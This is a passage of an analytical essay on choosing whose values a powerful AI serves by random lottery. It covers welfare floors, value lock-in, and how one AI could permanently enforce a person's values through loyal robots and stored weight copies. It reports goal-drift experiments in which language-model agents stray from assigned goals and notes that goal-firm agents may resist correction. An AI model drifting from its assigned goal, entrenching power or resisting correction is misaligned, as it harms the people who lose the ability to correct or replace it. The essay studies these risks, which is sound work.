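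A more serious difficulty is that the data are a poor measure of how strongly people feel. People click on the other answer whether the first would slightly annoy them or ruin them. The fitting method estimates strength from consistency, so a person who always makes the same kind of choice seems to care more than one who wavers. Wojtowicz and colleagues report that the pattern behind their worst case, a majority with a mild preference against a minority with an intense one, does not arise in the data, but pairwise choices would be a poor way to find it.

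### Floors under everyone's welfare

Averages also don't show whether some people are worse off. In the chatbot data, some people had negative welfare under the lottery, meaning that they would have preferred an AI that tossed coins. The same was true of some people under RLHF and under the policy that maximises total welfare.

As a remedy, Wojtowicz and colleagues proposed maximising total welfare while requiring θₙ·ψ ≥ bₙ for every person, where the floor bₙ is the lowest welfare that person *n* may receive. This gives the same solution as maximising a weighted total, with extra weight for anyone who would otherwise fall below their floor. Setting every floor at 0 ensures that nobody does worse than with the coin. In the chatbot data, floors of 0 removed the harm but lowered average welfare, and the loss grew as the floors rose towards 0. Nearly all of the loss came from protecting a small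 number of people.

Designers could instead set each person's floor at the welfare they would expect from the lottery. Some policy always meets these floors, because the single model that imitates the lottery does. Within the linear model, designers who know people's preferences can therefore always find a policy that everyone, before the draw, likes at least as much as the lottery, and that has at least as high a total welfare. They would give up strategyproofness, as in the earlier attempt to repair the lottery.

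### One draw or many

All these results concern expected welfare. In the linear model, drawing one person to decide everything gives each person the same expected welfare as drawing a new person for each query, but the actual outcomes can be very different.

Suppose Ana and Ben have ten holidays to plan, each still worth 10 points to whoever gets their favourite place. If they toss one coin for all ten, Ana gets either 100 points or 0, with equal probability. If they toss a coin for each holiday, she still expects 50 points, but she has an 89 percent chance of getting between 30 and 70 and only about a 0.1 percent chance of getting nothing. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 50 points with one toss and about 16 with ten.

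Wojtowicz and colleagues found that welfare differed least from person to person under the lottery when the AI's choices were nearly deterministic. This finding applies to a single model that imitates the lottery, and a chatbot that drew a new person for each of millions of queries would come very close to matching that model. It does not apply to one draw that settles everything, where the drawn person gets their ideal and everyone else gets whatever they happen to receive under it.

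If utility is not linear across decisions, the two methods differ even in expectation. Suppose Ana's satisfaction equals the square root of the number of holidays she spends at the sea, so the first matters more to her than the tenth. One toss for all ten holidays gives her an expected satisfaction of 1.58, a separate toss for each gives her 2.20, and taking turns gives her 2.24. The model in the paper cannot represent this because it values each decision separately and adds the results. Extra features can change how much a year of life is worth within one decision, but they cannot make the value of one decision depend on the outcome of another.

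In an earlier version of their paper, Wojtowicz et al. (2026) expected their approach to become more important as AI systems start to negotiate for people or allocate resources when the stakes are high. But none of the four datasets contains a choice that would affect a whole civilisation. The kidney and trolley questions concern life and death, but only for a few strangers at a time, and someone else wrote both options. A cruel person in the chatbot data could at most pick the worse of two answers to each query. With a powerful AI, the drawn person's values would also determine which options existed.

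The mathematics also excludes the worst cases. The AI could reverse all its choices, so the exact opposite of every achievable ψ is also achievable. Each person's worst policy is therefore exactly as bad, compared with the coin, as their best policy is good. Yudkowsky's example of a hell 100 times as bad as heaven is good cannot occur in this model. A powerful AI might also not leave people a way out, but those whom a chatbot serves badly can pool their resources and build another, as Conitzer and colleagues note.

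Floors could still help in a single draw if they applied to the result as well as to the average. The AI would then do whatever the drawn person valued most among the outcomes that kept everyone else above a minimum. People would have a reason to overstate what harms them, and someone would have to set the minimum. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that whoever chooses the floors and the odds gains power, but they do not say who that should be.

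## Why a single draw could be permanent

Human rulers lose power sooner or later. They die, their successors want different things, and the soldiers and officials they depend on sometimes stop obeying. A powerful AI that followed the values of one randomly chosen person might have none of these weaknesses. If so, nobody could hold a second draw after an unlucky first one.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made the most detailed case for this possibility in *AGI and Lock-in*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. The philosopher William MacAskill summarised and extended their argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI.

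Finnveden and his co-authors define value lock-in as a fall in uncertainty about which values will guide the powerful. Many different values might do so before lock-in, but only a few might afterwards, and anyone powerful is very unlikely to adopt others. By this definition, a ruler who could allow change but never will has still locked in their values. *What is lock in*, a survey of definitions, gives a simpler test from Riedel with two conditions, both open to doubt: a single decision-maker at the top of the world order, and values that do not change.

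### How the values could last

Forethought describes how a government that dominated the world could keep a constitution in force indefinitely, and the same steps would work for one person's values. The government would train an AI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It would build every military and police robot to obey that AI, and those robots would stop anyone from building robots that didn't. It would store copies of the AI's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in many places so that no single attack could destroy them all. Working copies would learn and change, so the government would regularly load the original to check that they still pursued the same goal, and it could ask the original what the constitution was meant to say.

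All this requires a way to give the AI the intended goal. If the developers slightly misread the chosen person's values, the AI's copies would preserve that mistake too.

The chosen person's values could keep governing after that person died, because the AI would need only its model of them. In Forethought's example, Stalin trains an AI in the 1950s to imitate him closely, then fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. Without outside interference, that regime could last indefinitely.

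New generations might not bring change either. Most minds created after AGI would probably be AIs, whose makers would choose what the AIs wanted, and parents might one day be able to choose what their children want. People in such a world could sincerely approve of whoever ruled it, so the ruler would not need to spy on them. But this depends on makers controlling what new minds want far more precisely than any parent or school can now.

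Dictators also need people to carry out their orders. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that a regime could secure permanent loyalty much more easily from AI supporters than from human ones. That helps a regime only once machines can do the work of soldiers, police and engineers, because until then the AI would rely on people who could refuse.

The remaining threats come from outside, through conquest, competition and inventions that upset the balance of power. A world government would have no competitors, and a civilisation that had already discovered almost every possible technology would face few new inventions. Forethought also considers a world where several powers survive because defence has become much easier than attack. The drawn person's values would then be permanent only in the AI's own territory, so the lottery would decide much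 less of the future.

A regime would not need all these advantages from the start. It might secure its position for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and use those to secure another forty. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose each stage is twice as long as the one before and carries a 5 percent risk of failure. Twenty stages would last about ten million years, and the regime would have a 36 percent chance of surviving them all. If the risk were 5 percent every decade instead, its chance of lasting even a thousand years would be 0.6 percent. The argument therefore works only if the risk per year keeps falling.

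### Whether the values would change anyway

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would make values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often change greatly. Software can last as long as anyone copies it, but it also changes and decays. Hanson sees good reasons to doubt that future AIs will keep their values in a separate part that the rest of the system doesn't change.

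Human history gives some support to this doubt. People learn most of their values from the culture around them, and over the past 150 years those values have changed much faster than genes could. It is hard to name arguments that would have persuaded people in 1870 to accept today's morals. If the values of a human or artificial mind are spread across many of its parts, they will tend to shift as those parts adapt to new circumstances.

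Drift also affects what we should compare the lottery with, because without lock-in the distant future would be shaped by whatever today's values had turned into. Someone who expects later generations to end up with terrible values may find a permanent draw less frightening than someone who expects values to improve.

Checking the working copies against a stored original answers part of Hanson's doubt, because drift would not matter if every check caught it. But the original would know only the world as it was when it was stored. To rule on technologies or kinds of mind that did not exist then, it would have to learn about them, and learning might change its values. Its keepers could load a fresh copy for every ruling, but each copy would face a less familiar world than the previous copy did and might have to assess systems much cleverer than itself.

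Researchers have begun to measure drift in today's AI systems, over much shorter periods. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) found that every agent tested tended to drift further from its goal when tasks were long and it was under pressure to pursue a different one. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the test with newer models. Each agent ran a fictional hedge fund with instructions to maximise profit, while news and messages pressed it to cut emissions instead. Every model except GPT-4o-mini, the oldest, kept to its goal for 30 rounds, with only minor fluctuations.

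The newer models did worse when they took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. A chain of AIs that read their predecessors' records might pass on drift in the same way. A stored original might also pick up the drift, since it would need some account of what had happened while it was switched off.

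In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models tools to rewrite their own standing instructions and let them decide when to stop. Across 54 runs, honesty, clarity and curiosity kept appearing in the instructions, even in a run with more than 100 revisions. But Stroganov measured the wording of the instructions, not the models' behaviour.

Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, gave coding agents short value statements, such as one favouring bold changes over safe ones, and restored the original wording before every session. Agents with different values built different programs and performed differently, but the differences in performance narrowed when the agents could revise their own values. These values concerned working style, not morals, but the experiment resembles the stored-original scheme on a tiny scale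 and suggests that restoring the original has an effect.

Low rates of drift in a short experiment are weak evidence that values would stay stable for centuries. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) followed simulated people through a series of conversations and found that 1.9 to 6.4 percent of them changed their values on the stricter of two measures, depending on the model. If each person had a 2 percent chance of changing in every period of history, only about 13 percent would be unchanged after a hundred periods.

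### Whether one AI could keep rivals out

Even an AI with perfectly stable values could lose power to a stronger rival. To be safe from rivals, it would need what Nick Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage". Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* quotes his definition: enough superiority, technological and otherwise, for complete world domination. The usual route is military, but the essay examines whether economic growth alone could be enough.

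A leading country could outgrow the rest of the world if growth kept speeding up. Suppose its output doubles in a year, then in six months, then in three, and a rival follows the same path a year behind. After a year the leader is twice the rival's size. Nine months later the leader has grown to eight times its original size, and the rival has not yet doubled once. If both had kept doubling once a year, the leader would have stayed at twice the rival's size. Forethought concludes that a leader could eventually produce more than 99 percent of the world's output, but only if it tried hard.

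Rivals might copy the leader's technology before that happened. In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one participant thought that stopping ideas from spreading would take a large, coordinated effort. Another replied that spying and leaks happen at human speed, so if AI made the leader's progress 100 times faster, its secrets would not leak 100 times faster.

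*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report by the research organisation RAND, describes how an early lead in AGI can become self-reinforcing when a country reinvests what it earns from using AI. It adds that a rival with equally good models may still lack the computing infrastructure or the widespread use of AI needed to catch up.

Dominating other countries would not settle whose values the AI served. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) says that a winner could forcibly stop every other AI programme but might be unstable internally, because an engineer or a hacker could plant a hidden way to take control of the AI and stage a "snap coup". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that people might lose control of AI altogether. In either case, the outcome might still be permanent, but the AI would not be serving the drawn person's values.

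Hanson doubts that a single AI would get so far ahead of all the others. He also expects that even a power that ruled Earth's civilisation for a very long time would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years. Holden Karnofsky had argued that advanced AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, but he admitted in *Weak point in “most important century”* that his treatment of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy".

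These are good reasons to doubt that one draw would settle everything forever, but weaker reasons to treat the draw as reversible. An arrangement that lasted a thousand years would be permanent for everyone in the lottery and for dozens of generations after them, and the participants could not know beforehand whether it would fail sooner.

### What repeating the draw would change

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 percent of people would bring disaster if drawn. A single permanent draw then carries a 1 percent risk, while 100 successive draws carry a 63 percent risk of at least one disaster. How much worse the successive draws are depends on whether people can reverse a disastrous draw and repair the damage. The table divides the future into 100 equal terms.

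| Arrangement | Chance of any disastrous term | Chance of permanent disaster | Average number of disastrous terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw for all 100 terms | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| A new draw each term, with all harm ending when the term does | 63% | 0% | 1 |
| A new draw each term, but the first disastrous choice is permanent | 63% | 63% | 37 |

If the harm from a bad choice always ends with the term, drawing a new person each term replaces a small chance that every term is disastrous with a larger chance that some are. The average number of disastrous terms is the same as with a single draw, but there is a 98 percent chance of having three or fewer. If a disastrous choice is permanent, however, each new draw adds another chance of ruining everything that follows.

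Most real arrangements would fall between these two. Suppose safeguards usually remove a disastrous choice at the end of the term. Repeated draws would carry a lower risk of permanent disaster than a single permanent draw only if the safeguards worked about 99 times in 100. The safeguards would also have to prevent harm that outlasts the term, since removing a person's values from the AI would not bring back anyone it had killed.

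### What waiting is worth

A permanent draw would also lock in mistakes that almost everyone shares. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) asks readers to imagine AI systems trained in the 1960s. Those systems would have had worse moral defects than today's, and many people at the time would have seen no problem with them. Someone drawn today would probably share some errors that later generations would recognise. Locking in that person's present opinions would leave less room to correct such errors than letting the AI extrapolate those opinions.

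Suppose people today have a 60 percent chance of choosing the better of two futures, and a century of debate would raise it to 80 percent. If the right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, choosing now is worth 0.6 and waiting is worth almost 0.8, because a century is a tiny part of a long future. Waiting is better unless there is more than a 25 percent chance that something worthless takes over in the meantime.

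The calculation assumes that debate improves people's judgement. In his book, MacAskill proposed a "long reflection", in which a safe and stable world would spend perhaps centuries working out what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible. Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has caused much of the moral change so far. If values merely drift, waiting a century gains nothing, because people then will be no more likely to choose well than people today.

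The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a related worry from the writer C. S. Lewis, who imagined one generation gaining the power to decide what all later ones would value. Lewis thought that such people would be tyrants unless they accepted an objective morality that bound them as well. Carlsmith disagrees, because creating people who have good values and are glad to exist need not enslave them. But he argues that civilisation should become far wiser before it makes any irrevocable choice about its future, and that the process should be fair, inclusive and politically legitimate. The lottery would leave the choice to one person's values, which concentrates power even more than Lewis's story, where a few hundred people rule over billions of their descendants.

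### Limits on the mandate

To keep options open, developers could let the drawn person's values govern for a limited time, say ten years. If the AI can overcome any opposition, nobody outside it can enforce that deadline, so the AI's own goals would have to include following the person's values until a certain date and then handing over power. Developers would be using the same method as the government with the permanent constitution, but to lock in a rule about terms.

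MacAskill's "lock-in paradox" is that people must lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson objects in his review that any central power strong enough to protect debate and limit competition could itself freeze values.

A deadline would not be enough by itself, because what the AI did before the deadline might determine what happened after it. The AI could reshape public opinion, design new minds or make binding commitments. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that advanced AI could let two parties make an agreement that would persist even if both came to regret it. A limited mandate would therefore have to forbid actions that are hard to reverse. Someone would have to decide which actions those are, which would be difficult since even a school curriculum has effects that last for decades. A stricter ban would make the lottery safer, but it would also reduce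 the influence of the chosen person's values.

In what amounts to a small test of an expiring mandate, Menon and colleagues told agents to minimise emissions until a threshold was reached and then return to maximising profit. The newer models consistently recognised when to switch. In a harder version, these models inherited the portfolio that GPT-4o-mini had built up, and most of them put new money into profitable shares but did not sell the green shares it already held. Menon and colleagues also note that agents that hold firmly to a goal may be harder to correct. The firmness that would keep stored copies faithful could therefore also make their mandate harder to end.

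The drawn person might not want to rule. If they believed nobody should govern everyone else, the AI could return power without waiting for an order. Forethought accepts that a dictator might give up power or reflect at length, but considers this less likely than entrenchment. Keeping power helps a person protect whatever they care about. Even a committed democrat might think it reckless to give it up if fascists could take over later. A dictator could also avoid ever hearing opposing arguments.

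Handing power back could make matters worse if it led to another draw. Suppose 90 percent of ordinary people would pass power to a new random person, while the disastrous 1 percent would always keep it. Each draw then has a 1 percent chance of leaving a disastrous person in charge, a 9.9 percent chance of leaving an ordinary person in charge, and an 89.1 percent chance of leading to another draw. The person who finally keeps power is disastrous about 9 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent under a single permanent draw. Returning power to elected governments would avoid this, but a disastrous person could still refuse to give it up.

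The developers are the most obvious people to enforce a limit. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* explains that the project building AGI would by default have ultimate control over it, including over changes to its constitution. If the developers kept an off switch, the lottery's result would stand only as long as they accepted it, but if they gave up the switch, they could not stop a disaster.

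Several governments could instead share control, so that none could change the AI's goals alone. Forethought describes treaties under which countries would build all their military and police AIs to obey the same agreement and check one another's systems for compliance. That would require much better methods of reading an AI's goals from its weights. Such a treaty could enforce an end date, but the governments would have to adopt it before the draw, because afterwards the AI might be able to stop them.

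## How likely a dangerous draw is, and how much it would cost

How strictly to limit the drawn person's mandate depends on how many people in the pool are dangerous and how much harm one of them could do. Nobody has measured either directly, so an estimate has to start from surveys in which psychologists have counted people with callous or cruel personalities and pollsters have counted people who approve of violence for a cause.

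### Counting callous and cruel people

Psychopathy is a personality pattern that combines a lack of guilt and empathy with manipulativeness and, on most definitions, impulsive or antisocial behaviour. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) pooled 16 samples totalling 11,497 adults and estimated that 4.5 percent of people are psychopaths, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 7.9 percent. Rates in the individual samples ranged from 0 to 21 percent.

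Much of this spread comes from how researchers define the condition. The standard instrument, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, has 20 items that an assessor scores after interviewing the person and reviewing their records. The maximum score is 40, and researchers usually count anyone who scores 30 or more as a psychopath, although some use 25 to identify a milder form. Studies that used this checklist or its short version found an average prevalence of 1.2 percent, with a margin of error from 0 to 3.7 percent. Studies that used other instruments, mostly self-report questionnaires, found 5.4 percent.

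A cut-off is partly arbitrary because these traits vary by degree, like height. *What is malevolence?*, an essay on dark personality traits and the long-term future, cites a survey of 43,093 US adults in which the rate of narcissistic personality disorder was 6.2 percent if only one symptom had to cause problems in the person's life, but 1 percent if every symptom had to.

Both kinds of instrument could miss the people it would be most dangerous to draw. The checklist comes from research on prisoners and gives points for juvenile delinquency and broken parole, so a ruthless person who obeys the law scores lower. Questionnaires rely on people to admit their faults. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that the most dangerous people are cruel and manipulative but control their impulses well. Such people rarely go to prison or see a therapist,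 and they have the motive and skill to hide what they are like.

The samples also don't represent humanity well. Seven of the 16 consisted of university students, and all 16 came from seven Western countries with about 6 percent of the world's population. The average was only 1.9 percent among ordinary residents, as opposed to students or employees of particular organisations. The average for men was 7.9 percent and for women 2.9 percent, though few of the studies reported the sexes separately.

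Sadism, or pleasure in other people's suffering, is closer to what people fear from a cruel ruler. The review *Sadism and Personality Disorders* reports mild, everyday sadism in about 7 percent of students sampled, and notes that some people may not admit to it. In *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, sadists volunteered to kill bugs more often than other people, and sadism scores predicted unprovoked aggression against an innocent person when aggression was easy.

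Psychologists have also combined such traits into a single score called the dark factor, which measures how ruthlessly people pursue their own interests at others' expense while finding reasons to justify it. *What is malevolence?* reports that 16.7 percent of more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. On a website where anyone can take the test, about 3 percent of people score at least 4 out of 5. Someone who agreed with every dark statement would score 4. These visitors are not a random sample, however, and some probably answer for fun.

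The dark factor is the only one of these measures with data from most of the world. *Aversive societal conditions explain differences in “dark” personality* (Zettler, Lilleholt and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly two million people across 183 countries. According to the University of Copenhagen's summary, *“Dark” personality thrives in societies with corruption and inequality* (2025), average scores were higher in places that had more corruption, inequality, poverty and violence about 20 years earlier. Indonesia and Mexico scored higher than Denmark and New Zealand. The link was moderate, and a correlation between countries does not prove that bad conditions make people ruthless. Careless respondents who tick the middle of the scale could also raise a country's average. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that figures from rich Western countries hold for everyone.

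### Cruelty for a cause

Some people who are not cruel by temperament would do terrible things with a powerful AI because they believe that justice or God requires it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, which builds on the work on malevolence, describes fanatics as people who are certain they are right, divide humanity into good and evil, and will use any means to win. It finds that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten deadliest atrocities since 1800.

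The essay estimates that 500 million to one billion people, or 6 to 12 percent of humanity, are fanatics. It uses survey support for ideological violence as a stand-in for fanaticism. For example, it estimates that about 100 million African Christians think violence against civilians in defence of their religion is sometimes or often justified, and that about 150 million Muslims think the same of suicide bombing. The data on violent ethnic nationalism are so thin that the estimate ranges from 50 million to 400 million people.

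The figures may be too high, because telling a pollster that violence is sometimes justified has no consequences, or too low, because some people hide such views. Many people who excuse an attack by their own side would also be appalled by a world in which such attacks never ended.

The same essay describes a survey that bears more directly on the lottery. Researchers asked 3,082 adults in six countries whether, if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish evil people with extreme suffering forever. They counted only people who agreed, who separately chose "forever" as the right length of punishment for the worst people, and who thought that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved it. People who met all three conditions made up 11 to 14 percent of respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, and 19 to 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

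These numbers are alarming, but they are weak evidence. The researchers discarded about two-thirds of the participants for failing their inclusion criteria, which left 1,084. The participants came from online panels that do not represent their countries, and many gave inconsistent answers. Paid participants may also click through an abstract question about hell without thinking. Support for creating hell correlated only modestly with sadism (0.25), so a test for sadism would miss many supporters.

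### What a score leaves out

A personality score compares people who need other people's cooperation, fear punishment, and can't do much harm. A person whose values governed a powerful AI would have none of these constraints, and nobody has observed people in that position.

Removing the constraints could make someone with a high psychopathy score either more or less dangerous. Someone who now keeps a cruel wish to themselves could have the AI carry it out. But many callous people lie, bully and steal to get money or status, and they would have no need to if the AI could give them whatever they wanted. Impulsiveness also raises the score, but it would matter little if the AI acted on the person's considered values rather than their impulses.

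*What is malevolence?* also cites a study in which even people with fairly high levels of dark traits rated those traits as more unpleasant than pleasant. If an AI followed what such a person valued instead of how they behaved, it might do much less harm than the person's trait score suggests. But good intentions don't guarantee safety, since Stalin did enormous harm even though he seems to have believed in his cause and repeatedly risked his life and freedom for it.

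Cruelty only partly predicts willingness to harm others, even in hypothetical situations. *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy* reports correlations of 0.37 and 0.44 between everyday sadism and people's stated willingness to hurt others in written scenarios. Squared, these mean that sadism accounted for 14 to 19 percent of the differences in willingness. They don't measure what people would do if they learned that they held real power.

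The harm from a cruel wish also depends on whom it targets. Someone who wants "some people" to suffer may be thinking of one violent former partner. Carrying out that wish would be terrible for one person and make little difference to the other eight billion. If the person wanted to punish 1 percent of humanity forever, there would be 80 million victims. In the hell survey, more than half of the participants thought that at least 1 percent of people deserved unbearable pain forever, and a quarter thought that at least 7 percent did. If they meant it, even an ordinary person could be a dangerous draw.

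### Ordinary indifference

*What is malevolence?* defines malevolence broadly enough to include failing to value other people's well-being. By that definition, almost everyone is malevolent to some degree, because they care more about themselves and those close to them than about strangers.

People have caused enormous harm without hating their victims. The essay on fanaticism attributes the atrocities in King Leopold's Congo mainly to greed. It also notes that the Atlantic slave trade killed more than 15 million people, and that factory farming kills hundreds of billions of animals a year. Most people who have bought slave-grown sugar or factory-farmed meat wanted the product without wanting anyone to suffer, and gave little thought to how others produced it.

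The person drawn might be indifferent to the rest of the world and want only a long, pleasant life for themselves and their family. The AI would then have no reason to feed other people, protect them from one another, or leave them the land and energy they needed. It might also do nothing about local tyrants who already ruled them.

Selfish wishes are easy to satisfy, though. The essay on fanaticism suggests that most people would be happy with a galaxy or two for themselves, whereas a moral vision can require the whole universe. A selfish person with even a little goodwill might leave everyone else extremely well off, because they would hardly notice what they gave away. The danger is greatest for those the person feels no goodwill toward, which for many people would include animals and perhaps minds that run on computers.

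### What share of extreme draws is too many

We can now ask how common extreme draws would have to be to make the lottery a bad bet. Set the value of an empty future at 0. Let *a* be what an average ordinary draw is worth to you, let *L* be the size of the loss from an extreme draw, and let *p* be the share of people in the pool whose selection would be extreme. The lottery's expected value to you is

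(1 − *p*)*a* − *pL*.

The draw's expected value is 0 when *p* = *a*/(*a* + *L*). If an ordinary draw is worth 1 and an extreme draw is worth −100, the break-even share is 1/101, or about 0.99 percent. If extreme people make up a larger share of the pool than that, you would be better off with an empty future than with the draw.

| Value of an ordinary draw | Break-even share if *L* = 10 | Break-even share if *L* = 100 | Break-even share if *L* = 1,000 |
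|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1 | 9.1% | 0.99% | 0.10% |
| *a* = 0.5 | 4.8% | 0.50% | 0.05% |
| *a* = 0.1 | 0.99% | 0.10% | 0.01% |

The break-even share depends only on the ratio of *L* to *a*, so making the disaster ten times worse has the same effect as making ordinary draws ten times less attractive. A time limit that worked equally well on everyone would shrink *a* and *L* by the same proportion and leave the break-even share unchanged. It would help only if it shortened the rule of extreme people more than that of ordinary people, and extreme people are the most likely to resist it.

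A survey cannot determine *L*. If you set *L* at 100 when *a* is 1, you would accept a 0.9 percent risk of the disaster for the sake of an ordinary draw, but not a 1.1 percent risk. Someone who thinks that nothing could be much worse than an empty future might choose an *L* of 1 and tolerate an extreme share of up to 50 percent. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can make up for endless torture would reject the lottery at any share above zero. The formula helps people check that their views are consistent, but it cannot show which of these two people is right.

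The surveys leave *p* almost as uncertain. Suppose *a* is 1, *L* is 100, and only one of the groups below contains extreme people. The last column gives the proportion of that group who would have to be extreme for the lottery to break even.

| Group | Estimated share of people | Proportion who would have to be extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopaths, by the standard checklist | 1.2% | 83% |
| People with a dark factor score of 4 or more | 3% | 33% |
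| Psychopaths, by all instruments | 4.5% | 22% |
| Ideological fanatics | 6–12% | 8–17% |
| People who would create hell | 11–25% | 4–9% |

The groups overlap, so we can't add up their shares. If even one in ten of those who say they would create hell meant it, then on these values the lottery would be worse than an empty future. But if nearly all of them would drop the idea once they understood what it involved, and few psychopaths want anything worse than comfort and admiration, the extreme share could be far below 0.99 percent. The evidence doesn't rule out either possibility.

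Suppose half the pool is so indifferent that a future under their values would be worth 0 to you, no better than an empty one. The break-even share of extreme people then falls by half, to about 0.5 percent. Compared with a pool of ordinary people, the indifferent half lowers the lottery's expected value by 0.5. Extreme people lower it by only 0.1 if they are 0.1 percent of the pool, but by about 1 if they are 1 percent. Indifference therefore matters more than cruelty if extreme people are rare or if *L* is modest.

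An empty future is also a low standard for judging the lottery. If a compromise worth *b* is available, the lottery is better only when *p* is below (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *L*). If *b* is 0.5, and *a* and *L* are still 1 and 100, that limit is about 0.5 percent.

The alternative to the lottery might instead be rule by whoever wins a struggle for the AI. If the winner's values would also be worth either *a* or −*L* to you, the lottery is better whenever a random person is less likely than the winner to be extreme, however large *L* is. Althaus and Baumann similarly note that government officials chosen at random are as likely to be malevolent as the population at large, which may be an improvement on a contest that rewards ruthlessness. But a good selection process could do better than chance.

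There is a little evidence that ambitious careers attract dangerous people. Sanz-García and colleagues found an average psychopathy rate of 12.9 percent in samples from organisations, which included executives, purchasing staff and employees of an advertising agency. That figure comes from only three studies and 668 people, few of whom had power comparable to a head of state's.

### When the lottery is only a threat

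In Yudkowsky's example, 1 percent of people want to create a hell 100 times as bad as heaven is good. That is just above the break-even share of 0.99 percent. In his 2023 note on Arbital, he called the underlying problem "negative skew", meaning that a hostile person can do 100 units of harm with resources that a friendly person would use to do at most 1 unit of good.

Cederborg's objection to the bargaining parliament prompted the note. Cederborg developed the objection further in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, using the example of Bill, who believes that everyone else deserves to suffer. The worse the suffering Bill wants to inflict, the more the other delegates will concede to stop him from voting for it.

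Suppose people like Bill are 0.1 percent of the population. If their hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, the lottery is worth 0.999 − 0.1 = 0.899 to everyone else, so the other delegates would give up at most about a tenth of the future to avoid it. If the hell is 1,000 times as bad, the lottery is worth 0.999 − 1 = −0.001, and they would give up everything. Bill's group has more power in the second case even though it is no larger.

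In a real draw, their chance of winning would stay at 0.1 percent whether they wanted to torture people or merely annoy them.

Delegates make concessions to Bill, however, because they expect to lose by the lottery, and they would expect to lose just as much if someone actually held it. In his note, Yudkowsky concluded only that nobody should bargain from this starting point, but for anyone who accepts his numbers, the same arithmetic is also a reason against holding the draw.

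Cederborg also examined two ways to repair the parliament. One is to drop the lottery and let the majority win. A united group of 51 percent could then have the AI hurt the other 49 percent as much as possible, even if its members cared very little about doing so. Under random dictatorship, the same group would have a 51 percent chance of getting its way, which is still a high risk but lower than under majority rule.

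The other repair is to allow only outcomes that make nobody worse off. Cederborg replied that this would leave the AI with no permitted options, because among billions of people, anything a powerful AI did would make someone worse off by their own standards, and so would doing nothing. Designers who wanted the lottery to guarantee everyone a minimum level of welfare would face the same difficulty. If each person's minimum were whatever they considered no worse than the present, one person who could not bear their neighbours' religious freedom might block every outcome, so the designers would have to decide which complaints counted.

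### Screening the pool

One precaution is to test people and exclude anyone flagged as dangerous from the draw. Suppose 1 percent of people are dangerous, and the test catches 80 percent of them but also wrongly flags 10 percent of everyone else. Out of 10,000 people, it would flag 80 of the 100 dangerous people and 990 of the 9,900 others. That leaves 8,930 people, of whom 20, or about 0.22 percent, are dangerous.

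This raises the lottery's expected value from −0.01 to 0.77, if an ordinary draw is worth 1 and an extreme one is worth −100. The lottery would now break even if *L*, the loss from an extreme draw, were about 445, up from 99.

But the test excludes 1,070 of the 10,000, or 10.7 percent. Among eight billion people that is 856 million, of whom about 792 million are harmless and only about one in 13 is dangerous.

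The calculation also assumes that the people screening misses are no worse than the people it catches. Althaus and Baumann's argument about clever, self-controlled people is a reason to think they are worse. Suppose drawing any of the 80 people caught would have meant a loss of 50, and drawing any of the 20 missed would mean a loss of 300, so that the average loss is still 100. The lottery's expected value after screening is then about 0.33, less than half what the simple calculation gives.

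No existing test works this well on people who want to pass it. Althaus and Baumann call for measures that people cannot manipulate, perhaps based on reports from former colleagues or on brain scans that detect pleasure at others' pain. They acknowledge that a cruel person can charm or bribe colleagues. Scientists would also have to develop the scans by studying psychopaths they had already identified, who may differ from those who avoid detection.

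Whoever controlled the test would have great power over the result. Althaus and Baumann warn that governments could falsely brand their opponents as psychopaths. If everyone expected the test to exclude a tenth of humanity, mostly by mistake, a government could also exclude an unpopular minority of a few percent without changing the total much. Even an honest test would probably exclude more men than women, and a test based on the dark factor would exclude more people from poor and violent countries. These groups' values would then have less chance of governing the AI, partly because of conditions they had not chosen.

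The organisers could test only the person they had drawn, and draw again if that person failed. This gives everyone the same chances as screening the whole pool, and about nine in ten people drawn would pass. The organisers could also investigate one person much more thoroughly than eight billion. Althaus and Baumann compare such screening to a top-secret security clearance, for which investigators may interview former spouses and read psychiatric records. But the examiners would know whom they were rejecting. If they could fail anyone they liked, a group that made up 5 percent of humanity and controlled the test could keep failing people until it drew one of its own members, which would take about 20 draws on average.

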